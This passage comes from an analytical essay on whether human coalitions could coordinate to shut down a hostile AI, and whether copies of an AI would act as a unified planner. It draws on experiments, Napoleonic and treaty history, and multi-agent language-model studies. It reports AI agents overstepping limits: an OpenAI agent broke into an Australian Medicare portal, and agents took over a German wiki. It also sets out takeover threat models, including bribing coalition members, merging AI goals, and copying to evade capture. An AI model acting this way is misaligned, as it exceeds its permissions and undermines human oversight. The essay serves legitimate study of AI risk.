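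Groups without bots solved 20 of 30 games, with a median time of 232 seconds. Groups with bots in the three best-connected positions, each choosing at random 10 percent of the time, solved 17 of 20, with a median of 103 seconds. The bots' choices also changed how people elsewhere in the network played. These bots helped about as much as fixing three points at colours taken from a known solution, although they had no information about the network as a whole. Whether people knew they were playing with bots made no clear difference.

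No other combination of randomness and position made a significant difference. If the tests of the nine combinations were independent, chance alone would produce at least one result this strong about 13 percent of the time. A test of all the groups together also found differences, so the effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

After the colouring bots, which helped people search, the same two researchers tested bots on an incentive problem in *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (2020). They had 1,024 people in 64 networks choose whether to contribute to a common good. Cooperation usually declines in such games, but when bots intervened in who was connected to whom, it rose from 60.4 percent at the start to 79.4 percent at the end.

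### Larger teams at work

Open-source software projects keep a public record of who changed what, which lets researchers study team size outside the laboratory. Researchers using these records have reached opposite conclusions about whether people get more or less done as their team grows.

Didier Sornette, Thomas Maillart and Giuseppe Ghezzi reported in 2014 that, in groups of five to a few hundred active developers, output grows roughly as the number of developers to the power 4/3, so doubling the developers multiplies output by about 2.5. In 2016, Ingo Scholtes, Pavlin Mavrodiev and Frank Schweitzer reported that, across 58 projects with more than 30,000 developers in total, developers in larger teams each produced less. They linked this to the growing number of developers who depended on each other's work.

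The measured effect of team size on productivity depends partly on who counts as a member. Suppose a project has 20 developers. In a quiet week, five of them make two changes each, and in the week before a release all 20 make five each. If only the people active each week count as members, a team four times as large made ten times as many changes. But if all 20 developers count in both weeks, team size stayed the same and can't explain the difference. Christoph Gote and the three researchers behind the 2016 study argued in 2022 that measurement choices can explain such disagreements between studies, and that larger data sets don't remove them. Successful projects also attract more developers, so even a clear correlation wouldn't show that team size affects productivity.

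Experiments avoid that problem by assigning people to teams. Andrew Mao, Winter Mason, Siddharth Suri and Duncan Watts had 47 teams of 1 to 32 people map typhoon damage using social media messages. People in teams worked less hard than people working alone, but collaborated more as teams grew. The largest teams did better than the same number of people working separately. Mapping damage resembles emergency response more than colouring a network does, but one person's mistake couldn't ruin the map.

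In a 2021 study of 1,200 people, Abdullah Almaatouq, Mohammed Alsobay, Ming Yin and Duncan Watts tested how a task's complexity changes the value of working together. Participants assigned students to rooms, trying to satisfy the students as much as possible without breaking rules about who could live near whom. More students, rooms and rules made the task more complex. The researchers compared groups of three with sets of three people working alone. On complex versions, groups were as fast as the fastest of the three individuals and earned more points per minute than the most efficient one. Neither was true on simple versions. The best individual still tended to find a better solution than the group.

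A harder problem can therefore favour a group over its members working alone, because people can try different approaches and share what they find. But three people sharing one screen's worth of information avoid most of the problems a hundred states would face, and the study can't show whether the advantage holds at that size.

### Crowds against one strong player

Several public games have matched a group against a single strong opponent:

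| Game | Human side | How it chose moves | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garry Kasparov against the World, chess, 1999 | More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries | The move with the most votes, after advice from young experts | About a day per move | Kasparov won after 62 moves |
| AlphaGo against five professionals, Go, 2017 | Five leading Chinese players | Discussion | Two and a half hours per side, then a minute per move | AlphaGo won |
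| Magnus Carlsen against the World, chess, 2025 | About 143,000 people | The move with the most votes | A day per move | Draw after 32 moves |

In 1999, Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played a chess game against a crowd that chose its moves by vote. Most of the voters would have lost to him quickly alone, but together they held out for four months in a game he found extremely demanding. Their moves came mostly from analysis that Irina Krush, a 15-year-old official adviser, pooled from strong players and an online forum. Near the end, her advice for one move reached the voters too late, and they chose a different move. There were also complaints that people had voted more than once. Kasparov later acknowledged that he had been reading the crowd's public discussions, an advantage that an AI might also have over a coalition that deliberates openly.

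The Go match is weak evidence about how hard it is to coordinate. Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, lost all three of his own games against AlphaGo the same week. Even if the five professionals had agreed perfectly, they would probably still have lost, because AlphaGo was a much stronger player.

The crowd got its best result against Carlsen, but that doesn't show that 143,000 people can outthink him. By 2025, ordinary chess software was far stronger than any human, and nobody could check whether voters were using it at home. If enough of them were, the crowd only had to agree to follow its moves. The game also started from a randomly chosen position, which made memorised openings less useful to both sides.

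In all three games, the human side had a much simpler task than joint action. Everyone could see the whole board, all the players on that side wanted the same result, and the opponent had to wait for them to decide. In the two crowd games, the website also played the chosen move, so people who had voted for another one couldn't refuse to take part, whereas a vote to shut down a hundred networks would still need a hundred operators to carry it out.

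## Why real coalitions have failed or held

Historians, economists and official inquiries have documented why many coalitions failed. One way to sort the causes is to ask whether the members would have carried out the best joint plan if they had been given it. If not, the coalition failed because of its members' incentives rather than limits on communication or computation.

### Six coalitions against France

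Between 1792 and 1814, European powers formed six coalitions against France, which Napoleon led from 1799:

| Coalition | Years | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1792–97 | Prussia and Spain made separate peaces in 1795, and Austria did in 1797 |
| Second | 1798–1802 | Russia quarrelled with its allies and withdrew, then Austria and Britain made peace |
| Third | 1805 | Prussia stayed out, and Austria made peace after losing at Austerlitz |
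| Fourth | 1806–07 | France beat Prussia before the main Russian armies arrived, and Russia then changed sides |
| Fifth | 1809 | Austria fought with Britain as its only major ally and lost |
| Sixth | 1813–14 | Russia, Prussia, Austria, Britain and Sweden fought on until Napoleon abdicated |

Members often had something to gain by leaving. In late 1805, Prussia was close to joining the Third Coalition when Napoleon offered it Hanover, which belonged to the British king, in return for an alliance. Prussia accepted. A hostile AI could make a similar offer to a state that hesitates to join a shutdown.

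Communication also affected whether coalitions held. In October 1805, an Austrian army surrendered at Ulm while the Russians were still marching to join it. A popular explanation is the 12-day difference between the Austrian and Russian calendars, but some historians reject it.

By 1813, Napoleon had lost most of an army of about half a million men in Russia. Britain was paying its allies to keep fighting. The allied monarchs and their chief ministers travelled with the armies, so they could settle disputes in a few days instead of the weeks it would have taken by letter. In March 1814, Austria, Britain, Prussia and Russia each promised to keep 150,000 men in the field and not to make a separate peace. Britain also promised the other three a total of £5 million a year.

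The allies' plan against Napoleon for the autumn of 1813 needed very little computation. If one of their three main armies met Napoleon himself, it would retreat while the others attacked his marshals. Each commander mainly had to know whether Napoleon was in front of him. Within about two weeks, the allies won four battles against his subordinates and lost one to Napoleon at Dresden, where their largest army stayed and fought him. In October, the armies combined at Leipzig and beat him with far more troops than he had.

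Napoleon was about as close to a unified planner as a human opponent can be, but he could command only one battlefield at a time. An AI with many copies may be able to command several at once.

The historian Paul Schroeder argued that the powers finally held together because they had learned from years of broken settlements that Napoleon would never accept a lasting peace. On that view, their incentives changed. But France was also much weaker in 1813 than in 1805, so comparing the two years doesn't establish how much the better-organised coalition contributed.

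### Waiting for somebody else to fight

A state that faces a threat can balance against it by arming or finding allies, or it can pass the buck by leaving another threatened state to do the fighting. Thomas Christensen and Jack Snyder argued in 1990 that Britain, France and the Soviet Union all passed the buck in the 1930s. In 1914, European leaders believed that attackers had the advantage, so they rushed to support allies who might otherwise fall quickly. In the 1930s, they believed that defenders had the advantage, and each hoped that Germany would exhaust itself against somebody else.

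In August 1939, British and French officers went to Moscow to negotiate a military alliance. They travelled on a slow ship, and the head of the British delegation arrived without written authority to sign anything. The Soviet negotiators wanted permission for their troops to cross Poland, and Poland refused. On 23 August, the Soviet Union signed a pact with Germany instead.

In 1939, Britain, France and the Soviet Union could see that together they were stronger than Germany. A faster ship would have brought the British and French negotiators to the Soviet Union a few days sooner, but it would not have persuaded Poland to admit Soviet troops or made Britain keener on the alliance. The leaders did overestimate France's defence, and Germany defeated France in six weeks in 1940. If they had known this would happen, they might have had less reason to wait. States that expect to hold out alone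 against an AI for months could make the same mistake.

Norrin Ripsman and Jack Levy dispute this account of Britain. They argue that its leaders saw the danger and delayed to give themselves time to rearm.

In *Unanswered Threats*, Randall Schweller argued that domestic politics often leads governments to respond too weakly to a danger they could meet, which he called underbalancing. This is more likely when leaders disagree about the threat, elites or the public are divided, or the government fears losing power. France in the 1930s is one of his main cases. If he is right, a coalition of a hundred states depends on many more than a hundred decision-makers, because each state has to build a coalition at home before it can join one abroad.

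### A hundred and fifty members and one package

In 2001, the members of the World Trade Organization began a round of negotiations in Doha. They agreed to treat almost everything under negotiation as one package, which needed every member's consent. By 2008, the organization had 153 members. If each had independently been 99 percent likely to accept a package, the chance of all of them accepting it would have been only about 21 percent.

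The computational problem looks enormous. A hundred and fifty members form 11,175 pairs, and customs officials distinguish about 5,000 types of product, so negotiators could in principle have bargained over some 56 million separate tariffs. They used a formula for industrial goods instead. If a country's tariff was t percent, its new maximum would be

a × t / (a + t)

where a is a number that the members negotiate. The 2008 proposals set a at 8 for rich countries, so a tariff of 30 percent would have fallen to about 6.3 percent. At 20, one of the values for developing countries, it would have fallen to 12 percent. The members could therefore argue about a few numbers.

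In July 2008, ministers at the World Trade Organization had a list of 20 topics to settle. According to Pascal Lamy, its director-general, they came close to agreement on 18 and broke down on the nineteenth, which was how far imports of a farm product had to rise before a developing country could raise its tariffs to protect its farmers. The United States wanted a trigger of 40 percent and India wanted a much lower one, and both sides understood exactly what they disagreed about.

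A package that satisfied everyone may have existed without anyone finding it. The members had reasons to hide how much they would concede, so even a computer with unlimited power would have lacked the information to find one. Splitting the package helped the members reach a separate agreement in 2013 on simplifying customs procedures. That agreement let developing countries choose when to apply many of its rules.

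### The first months of the pandemic

On 30 January 2020, the World Health Organization declared an international emergency over the new coronavirus. Only 98 people outside China were then known to have it. An independent panel that reviewed the response in 2021 called February 2020 a lost month, because many governments waited to see what would happen.

Chinese laboratories had the virus's genetic sequence for more than a week before a scientist published it on 11 January, and the authorities had restricted what laboratories could release. Better equipment would not have fixed this communication failure.

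Governments had a simple plan for sharing COVID-19 vaccines. An international programme called COVAX would first give every country enough doses for the 20 percent of its people most in need. COVAX hoped to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021, but it delivered its billionth only in January 2022. Rich countries had bought early supplies for themselves, and India, where COVAX expected to get many of its doses, stopped exporting them during its own outbreak. Finding the best allocation of doses among all countries may be hard, but governments had a reasonable one and didn't follow it.

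### Why treaties attract few members

Barrett (1994) modelled treaties that no outside authority can enforce. In his first model, the number of members, the treaty's terms and the actions of outsiders all depend on one another. A simplified version works as follows:

1. Each of 100 identical countries decides whether to join a treaty on pollution.
2. The members choose together whether to cut their pollution, based on their total gain.
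3. Each outsider chooses for itself.

Suppose cutting pollution costs a country 10 and gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 4. A country outside the coalition won't cut, since it would pay 10 to gain 4. A coalition of two won't cut either, because each member would pay 10 to gain 8. A coalition of three will, because each member pays 10 and gains 12.

A treaty with three members is stable. If one leaves, the other two stop cutting, and the country that left loses its net gain of 2. A fourth country won't join, because it already gets 12 without cutting and would get only 16 − 10 = 6 as a member. In general, if cutting costs c and benefits each country by b, the stable number of members is the smallest whole number above c/b.

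When c is 10, the results for different benefits are:

| Benefit to each country from one cut | Stable members | Total gain if all 100 cut | Total gain from the stable treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 84 | 200 | 168 |
| 0.6 | 17 | 5,000 | 850 |
| 4 | 3 | 39,000 | 1,170 |

When cooperation has large benefits, a few members will find it worthwhile to continue after others leave, so the others lose little by leaving. Stable treaties are therefore smaller when there is more to gain from cooperation.

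In Barrett's second model, the game repeats, so countries can punish one another for cheating. A threat by all 100 countries to stop cutting forever if anyone cheats is not credible, because once someone had cheated, they would all gain by forgiving the cheat and starting again. Barrett therefore allows only punishments that the countries would not want to renegotiate, and again finds that treaties achieve little when many countries share a resource. *A Theory of International Co-operation* shows that the limit on the number of countries depends on the problem, and may be below three for one problem and at least 200 for another.

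*Co-operation vs. Free Riding in International Environmental Affairs* (Tulkens, 1997) compares this pessimistic view with a rival one from the theory of the core. The two views differ on what the other countries do when one leaves. In the last row of the table, each country gains 390 if all 100 cut. A country that leaves gains 396 if the other 99 keep cutting and nothing if they all stop, so it leaves in the first case and stays in the second. But each of the 99 would give up a gain of 386 by stopping, which makes their threat to stop hard to believe.

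Economists have also found large stable coalitions by changing the assumptions about costs, or by letting countries that benefit more pay those that benefit less. Barrett's result therefore applies to one kind of problem. His model assumes that every country knows all the costs and benefits and can instantly work out how the others will respond, so its coalitions are small entirely because of incentives, not because of limits on computation.

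If a shutdown needs every operator, each one wants to take part as long as the others will, as in the minimum-effort game. If 67 of 100 operators are enough, a coalition of exactly 67 is stable, but every operator would rather be one of the 33 who stay out.

### Two coalitions that held

In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which limited chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Every UN member state has since joined, and they have phased out about 99 percent of these chemicals.

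The Montreal Protocol changed the incentives that Barrett's model describes. Members restricted trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with outsiders, and a fund set up in 1990 paid developing countries' extra costs. In the example where all 100 countries cut pollution and gain 390 each, a country would gain 6 more by leaving. A trade penalty worth more than 6 would keep it in if the others were willing to impose it.

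Negotiators also avoided some of the computation. They multiplied the amount of each main chemical by the damage it did and limited the total, so each country could decide for itself which ones to cut first. A few companies made most of the chemicals and could develop substitutes. It would be harder to get agreement on a shutdown with no substitute for the lost networks.

The smallpox campaign is closer to a shutdown, because the virus could spread again from any country that failed to eliminate it. When the World Health Organization intensified the campaign in 1967, the disease was established in more than 30 countries and infected an estimated 10 to 15 million people a year. The United States and the Soviet Union supported the campaign despite the Cold War. The last natural case was in Somalia in 1977.

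The all-or-nothing goal helped the smallpox campaign. A country that had eliminated smallpox still had to vaccinate its own people while the disease existed elsewhere, so it had good reason to fund work in the remaining countries. The campaign also switched from trying to vaccinate nearly everyone to an easier plan, which was to find outbreaks and vaccinate the people around them. But it had ten years, and a virus can't learn a coalition's plans or bribe its members, as an AI might.

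### What a choice of cases can hide

In the failures above, members usually knew of a better joint plan, but some had reasons not to follow it. Faster computation alone would not have made Prussia turn down Hanover, settled the tariff trigger or stopped rich countries from buying vaccines first. These cases are therefore weak evidence that human coalitions fail because good plans are hard to compute.

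These cases are a poor sample because they are famous and left good records of what went wrong. Incentive failures leave evidence such as broken promises and angry letters, but people who never found a better plan may not know that one existed. Suppose half of all failures come from incentives and half from computation. If the records reveal the cause of 80 percent of the incentive failures and 20 percent of the computational ones, then 80 percent of the failures with a known cause will be incentive failures.

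Computational limits may also shape a coalition without causing an obvious failure. The allies of 1813 used a simple rule partly because three distant armies could not have carried out a complicated plan. A better plan may have existed, but historians would have no reason to mention it. Coalitions that never formed are also missing from the record, including any whose potential members could not work out how to cooperate.

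None of the opponents in past cases could compute much faster than the coalitions they faced. If an AI could change its position every hour, a coalition might fail for lack of a good plan even though all its members wanted to help. Past cases can show that solving the computational problem is often not enough, but not that solving it would be easy against an AI.

### An AI incident that took three months to report

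On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent that had been asked to research medical spending broke into an online portal for statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. It retrieved some non-public data, though OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen patient records. Nobody has suggested that the agent was trying to harm anyone or permanently escape control, but the response shows how long information about an AI can take to reach a government.

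Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the delay from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament in November:

| Step | Days |
|---|---|
| From the break-in to OpenAI's internal record, made by 12 August | Up to 54 |
| From that record to OpenAI's email on 10 September | At least 29 |
| From the email to the prime minister's office on 19 September | 9 |

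More computation could have shortened the first step. OpenAI found the incident only by going back over billions of agent runs. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that the company later used about 7,000 specialised processors, costing more than $500,000 a day, to look for others. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told the parliamentary inquiry that OpenAI now monitors training in real time. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that this allowed the company to warn the state of New South Wales of another break-in within 48 hours.

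The second step was a choice. Kwon said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and that staff had treated the matter as technical. Incentives may have contributed, since companies could decide for themselves whether to disclose such incidents (Computertrends, *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*). In another case, OpenAI agents had taken over a German wiki, which the company confirmed only after a news report. Fortune (2026) describes claims by unnamed employees that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had done so. These claims don't establish why the Australian notice was late.

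The last nine days were mostly a communication failure. OpenAI emailed an address for security tips from the public, and nobody at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, noticed for almost 36 hours. The agency confirmed the weakness and took the portal offline on 15 September, but rated the incident low impact. Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it only on 19 September, the day a ministerial adviser asked whether anyone had told the institute. The agency's security chief also planned to ask OpenAI to say nothing in public unless both sides agreed.

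On 10 November, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the incident. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* said that companies would have to report such behaviour immediately. But Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes weaker wording, that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", and EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that this creates no new duty yet. The government plans to introduce AI legislation in 2027. A legal duty to report would change the incentives in the second step, but officials would still have to pass the message on.

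### A channel between rivals

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold regular talks and set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which match closely except that the United States calls the subject "super intelligence" and China calls it AI.

On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said a summit in Shenzhen the following week would advance the talks. He expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said their interests would not always coincide.

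Such a channel could help with a problem from the RAND exercises, in which Smith and colleagues found that players needed to know who was behind the attack before they could shape an international response. A quick message from Beijing might help Washington tell a rogue AI from a Chinese operation, if Washington believed it. But the announced agreement covers talking, and doesn't commit either country to report an embarrassing incident or to shut anything down.

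### Who would have to act

Most of the options against a rogue AI that Vermeer examined would need other people's help, although he chose ones that the United States might conceivably carry out alone:

| Option | Whose cooperation it would need |
|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions in space to damage electronics | Other nuclear powers, which would have to believe that it was not an attack on them |
| Withdrawing the routes that carry internet traffic | Nearly all the largest network providers, most of them probably outside the United States |
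| Shutting down the root servers for internet addresses | All 12 operators |
| Disconnecting exchange points and undersea cables | Thousands of people at hundreds of sites, with almost every country's agreement |

The targets are often easy to identify. Vermeer estimates that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt most internet traffic. A list this short is easy for a computer to handle, and few people would have to be persuaded. But disrupting most traffic might not be enough, since a capable AI could find other routes through satellites, private cables and smaller networks.

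The options also differ in how much they would harm the people who have to agree to them. Vermeer expects that shutting down the internet without preparation would do massive economic harm and disrupt public safety and other essential services. An operator might refuse to take that risk on another government's word that the AI was dangerous enough to justify it.

A successful internet shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to remove it from every infected machine without using the internet to coordinate, so they would need to agree on the clean-up and distribute the instructions before cutting the connections.

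## Whether many copies of an AI act as one planner

The third premise of the argument from hardness treats a hostile AI as a unified planner, with one goal and one pool of information. But an AI running on thousands of machines could consist of systems that have different goals or information, or that interfere with each other. As *Some thoughts on AI could defeat all of us combined* objects, the argument that AIs could win through numbers assumes they can coordinate fluidly.

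### Merging goals

The hostile AIs might come from several developers and have different goals. Some writers expect that they could still merge, by jointly building a successor that pursues a compromise between their goals and then handing everything over to it. Human organisations have no equivalent. Large companies lose a lot to shirking, infighting and monitoring, because nobody can enforce a deal in which everyone stops.

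Suppose two AIs, A and B, both want a group of data centres worth 100. A would win a fight with probability 0.9, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. A can expect 0.9 × 100 − 10 = 80 from a fight, and B can expect 0.1 × 100 − 10 = 0. Both would do better to draw lots with the same odds, which is worth 90 to A and 10 to B. But A can still attack if it loses the draw. If it would do so, B has only a 1 percent chance of keeping the data centres, because it must win both the draw and the fight. If a single successor replaces both AIs, neither is left to break the agreement.

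The two AIs still have to agree on the successor's goal. They might have it maximise 0.6a + 0.4b, where a and b are the numbers of data centres working towards A's and B's goals. Each data centre then adds 0.6 if it works towards A's goal and 0.4 if it works towards B's, so the successor will use all of them for A's. B would do better to insist on a fixed share of the data centres.

Disagreements about facts complicate the terms further. If A thinks chip prices will fall with probability 0.8 and B thinks the probability is 0.2, both will prefer a successor that serves A's goal if prices fall and B's if they don't. Each sees an 80 percent chance that the successor will serve its own goal, which is better than an even split. The successor would be a single planner, but neither AI could say in advance which goal that planner would serve.

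Sceptics doubt that AIs would be any better at coordinating than people are. Current AI systems are neural networks, which store whatever goals they have in billions of numbers called weights, and nobody knows how to extract those goals as a formula that two systems could average. AIs could show each other their weights, but this would do little to build trust until someone can interpret weights much better. An AI could also test a copy of its partner in a simulation, but the copy might behave well only because it recognises the test. Similar training is a weak reason to expect similar aims, since people are at least as similar to one another and still fight. Breaking a deal may even be easier for an AI than for a person, because an AI might escape the police by copying itself to another country.

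Believers in merging reply that the successor doesn't need a formula, because it could run both networks, have each rate every plan, and add up the ratings. Each AI would have to isolate the part of itself that does the rating and prove to the other that the part is genuine. They also argue that AI designers can explore far more kinds of mind than evolution did, and that minds that coordinate well will have an advantage. That is a good reason to expect such minds eventually, but a weak reason to expect them in the first AI that humans have to fight.

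Another reply is that AIs will eventually coordinate much better than people, but that this ability will grow gradually. On this view, people will hand over control when AIs are only modestly better than humans at coordinating and still far from perfect, so humans will never face a perfectly united AI side while they are in charge. This is most convincing if control passes slowly and by consent. A hostile AI might try to take control sooner, but it would be limited to whatever ability to coordinate it had at the time.

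### Copies of one system

If every AI on the hostile side is a copy of the same system, the AIs may not need to merge. Copies start with the same weights, and whoever controls their training can send them all the same update, changing their knowledge and goals. No government can change its citizens this way. This is the best argument for the third premise, and it doesn't require AIs to solve any of the problems of merging.

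A copy's goals also depend on its instructions and on what has happened to it. A copy negotiating for a buyer will try to get a lower price than a copy negotiating for the seller, even though their weights are identical. So a billion running instances of a model are not automatically one agent. In one thought experiment, billions of digital copies of the mathematician John von Neumann do various jobs around the world. They might conclude that they should be in charge and act together, or each might side with the people it works for. People who have discussed the case disagree about which would happen.

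Current AI systems don't always pursue a shared goal, even when given one. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* tested eight language models in a task where they were told to maximise the group's revenue and lost nothing by helping the others. OpenAI's o3 reached only 17 percent of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50 percent. The researchers automated one side of the communication to distinguish models that couldn't cooperate well from those that could but didn't. Several capable models withheld information although they gained nothing by it, and a small reward for sharing got such models to cooperate.

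These models had no plan of their own against anyone, so the result is little evidence of how copies of a hostile AI would treat each other. But it is a reason not to assume that more capable systems will automatically cooperate better.

Humans' ability to split the AIs also depends on whether the AIs share a goal. Humans could offer a deal to any AI that exposes the others, much as an AI could bribe members of a human coalition. If ten different systems each have an independent 10 percent chance of accepting, there is about a 65 percent chance that at least one will. Ten copies in the same situation would probably all make the same choice, so the chance would stay close to 10 percent. The AIs would also have to believe the offer, and humans may find it hard to promise credibly that an AI will keep a large share of future resources.

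### What copies don't share

Even copies of an AI with exactly the same goal receive different information once they start running. If they can't pool it, team planning is as hard for them in the worst case as it is for humans with a common goal. Sharing weights helps a copy predict what another would do in a given situation, but it still has to find out what situation the other is in.

Kim, Gu and colleagues point out in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) that a single agent keeps everything it has seen in one memory, while a team has to compress what each member knows into messages. Copies of an AI can exchange messages far faster than people can, but each can take in only a limited amount at once. If 10,000 copies each send a report of 500 tokens (words or parts of words), a coordinator that reads them all has to take in 5 million tokens. If it can hold only 1 million,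 the copies need a layer of middle managers, and details may get lost between levels, as they do in human hierarchies.

Future AIs may be able to avoid some of this loss. Kim and colleagues suggest that they could share their internal states directly instead of turning their reasoning into text. Communication would then take fewer resources, but a copy would still have to process whatever it received.

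### What happens when AIs divide the work

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 OpenAI agents had coordinated their work during the July incident involving Hugging Face, though only about 700 of them joined the attack. Controlled experiments have used much smaller teams, but they allow researchers to compare a team with a single agent on the same task.

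Kim and colleagues compared 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Teams and single agents had the same tools, instructions and computing budget. Most teams had three working agents. In some, the agents worked independently and a program simply joined their answers. In others, a coordinator assigned the work and checked the results.

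| Task | Single agent's success rate | Change with a coordinator | Change with independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | +0.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −1.2% | −11% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −3.1% | −14.9% |
| Tasks on a command line | 34.4% | −19.2% | +1.7% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −50.3% | −70.0% |

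The changes are relative, so a gain of 80.8 percent took financial analysis from a success rate of 34.9 percent to 63.1 percent. That task divides naturally because one agent can look at news and regulation, another at company filings and a third at how the business operates. Making an object in Minecraft is not naturally divisible in this way. A single agent built a stone wall by looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting the wall. A team with a coordinator assigned one agent to the recipe and another to check the inventory, which everyone could already see. Only the third agent did anything necessary, and the team used much of its budget on messages.

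Across all the tasks and team structures, the average change was −0.3 percent, so simply adding agents made almost no difference overall. The cost of coordination shows up in the number of turns, meaning steps in which an agent reasons and responds:

| Structure | Average turns | Increase over a single agent |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 7.2 | – |
| Independent agents | 11.4 | 58% |
| Agents that debate each other | 26.1 | 263% |
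| Coordinator | 27.7 | 285% |
| Coordinator and direct messages between agents | 44.3 | 515% |

Every structure had about 4,800 tokens for reasoning. A single agent could therefore use about 667 tokens per turn, but a team with both a coordinator and direct messages could use only about 108. The results show what an AI loses by splitting a fixed amount of computation, but a hostile AI with plenty of spare hardware might use more.

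Kim and colleagues also used records of what the agents did to estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused. By this measure, independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and teams with a coordinator 4.4 times. Failure rates differed much less. On average, independent teams failed 63 percent of tasks and single agents 53.4 percent, a ratio of about 1.2.

The most reliable finding in *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (journal version, 2026) was that teams of agents added little or made things worse once a single agent could do more than about 45 percent of a task's problems by itself. If this holds for stronger systems, a very capable AI may prefer to have one copy do any job that one copy can manage. It would still need many copies for jobs in many places at once, such as keeping control of a hundred data centres.

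### Who assigns the tasks

Some tasks can't go much faster however many agents work on them. If a fraction p of the work can be shared among s agents and the rest has to happen in sequence, Amdahl's law, a standard result in computing, says that s agents can be at most

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast as one.

| Share of work that agents can divide | Greatest speed-up with 5 agents | Greatest speed-up with unlimited agents |
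|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.6 times | 10 times |
| 50% | 1.7 times | 2 times |
| 20% | 1.2 times | 1.25 times |

If a tenth of a task has to happen in sequence, even 300 million copies of an AI could finish it only ten times as fast as one copy. This limit applies to humans too, and it holds even if coordination takes no time or resources.

Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, tested how close teams of one to five identical agents come to acting as one planner. The agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2, and each team had to complete 20 connected programming jobs. When the researchers assigned the jobs in advance, the median speed-up over a single agent was 1.36 times. When the agents had to divide the jobs among themselves, it was 0.88 times, so a typical team was slower than one agent.

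The agents in these self-organised teams were copies with the same goal, yet they edited the same file at the same time, replaced each other's finished work and started jobs before the work they depended on was done. Their code failed a median of 19 tests, compared with 4 for teams with assigned jobs. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) similarly reports that two coding models working together did worse than one alone.

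Assigning jobs in advance doesn't remove every inefficiency. On projects where most jobs depended on others, Mieczkowski and colleagues found that teams with assigned jobs used 5.83 times as many tokens as a single agent on average and were only 1.13 times as fast. They also lost more time waiting for slow members than self-organised teams did, because nobody else could take over a slow agent's job. The median gap between the slowest agent and the average was 2.64 seconds, compared with 1.42 seconds when teams organised themselves.

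These results support the third premise only if one part of the AI directs the rest. Copying alone didn't make the agents act as one planner, but a plan made in advance removed many of their conflicts. A hostile AI could appoint a coordinator, and copies that shared its goal would have no reason to disobey. A hundred states could also appoint a coordinator, but it would have to persuade them to follow its plan. The AI's advantage would come mainly from having fewer incentive problems, since the plan could be just as hard to compute.

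### Larger teams and newer models

Researchers have only begun to test how coordination overhead grows with the number of agents. Kim and colleagues tried teams of up to nine. An older Google model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, did best with seven agents, while the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro gained little from having more than five under a coordinator. Kim and colleagues estimated from the average number of turns in their small teams that turns grow roughly as the number of agents to the power 1.7. A team of ten would then need about 157 turns, or 22 times as many as a single agent. This is an extrapolation, and organising the agents better could make it wrong.

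Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, used teams of 1 to 32 agents to build eight web applications. All the agents ran on Moonshot's kimi-k2-turbo-preview. The number of tokens per agent fell as teams grew to about eight members and then rose, while the total number of tokens kept rising with team size. Wu and colleagues treat eight as the most efficient size because it used the fewest tokens per agent. But teams of eight still used more tokens in total than smaller teams, and this test didn't measure whether larger teams built better applications.

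They also designed a team with specialised roles and a coordinator, and compared it with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on five applications. The team completed 85.7 percent of the required functions and Claude Code 82 percent, with almost the same number of tokens. The team took 214.5 seconds on average and Claude Code 159.7, but most of that difference came from one application. Five applications are too few to establish that either approach is better, but the results suggest that a well-organised team need not use many more tokens or take much longer than a single agent.

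There is some evidence on whether newer models differ. Kim and colleagues repeated their web search test with three models that they had not used to develop their predictions:

| Model | Single agent | Best team |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 36% | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34% | 48% |

All three models still gained from teamwork, and GPT-5.2, which did best as a single agent, gained least. With the two Gemini models, even agents working independently did better than a single agent, unlike in most of the earlier tests. Unlike the other models that Mieczkowski and colleagues tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6 achieved a speed-up not significantly below the limit set by Amdahl's law when they assigned its jobs in advance and most of the jobs were independent. AI companies have since released stronger models, so the measured overheads may already be out of date. Developers also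 have good commercial reasons to train agents to work together.

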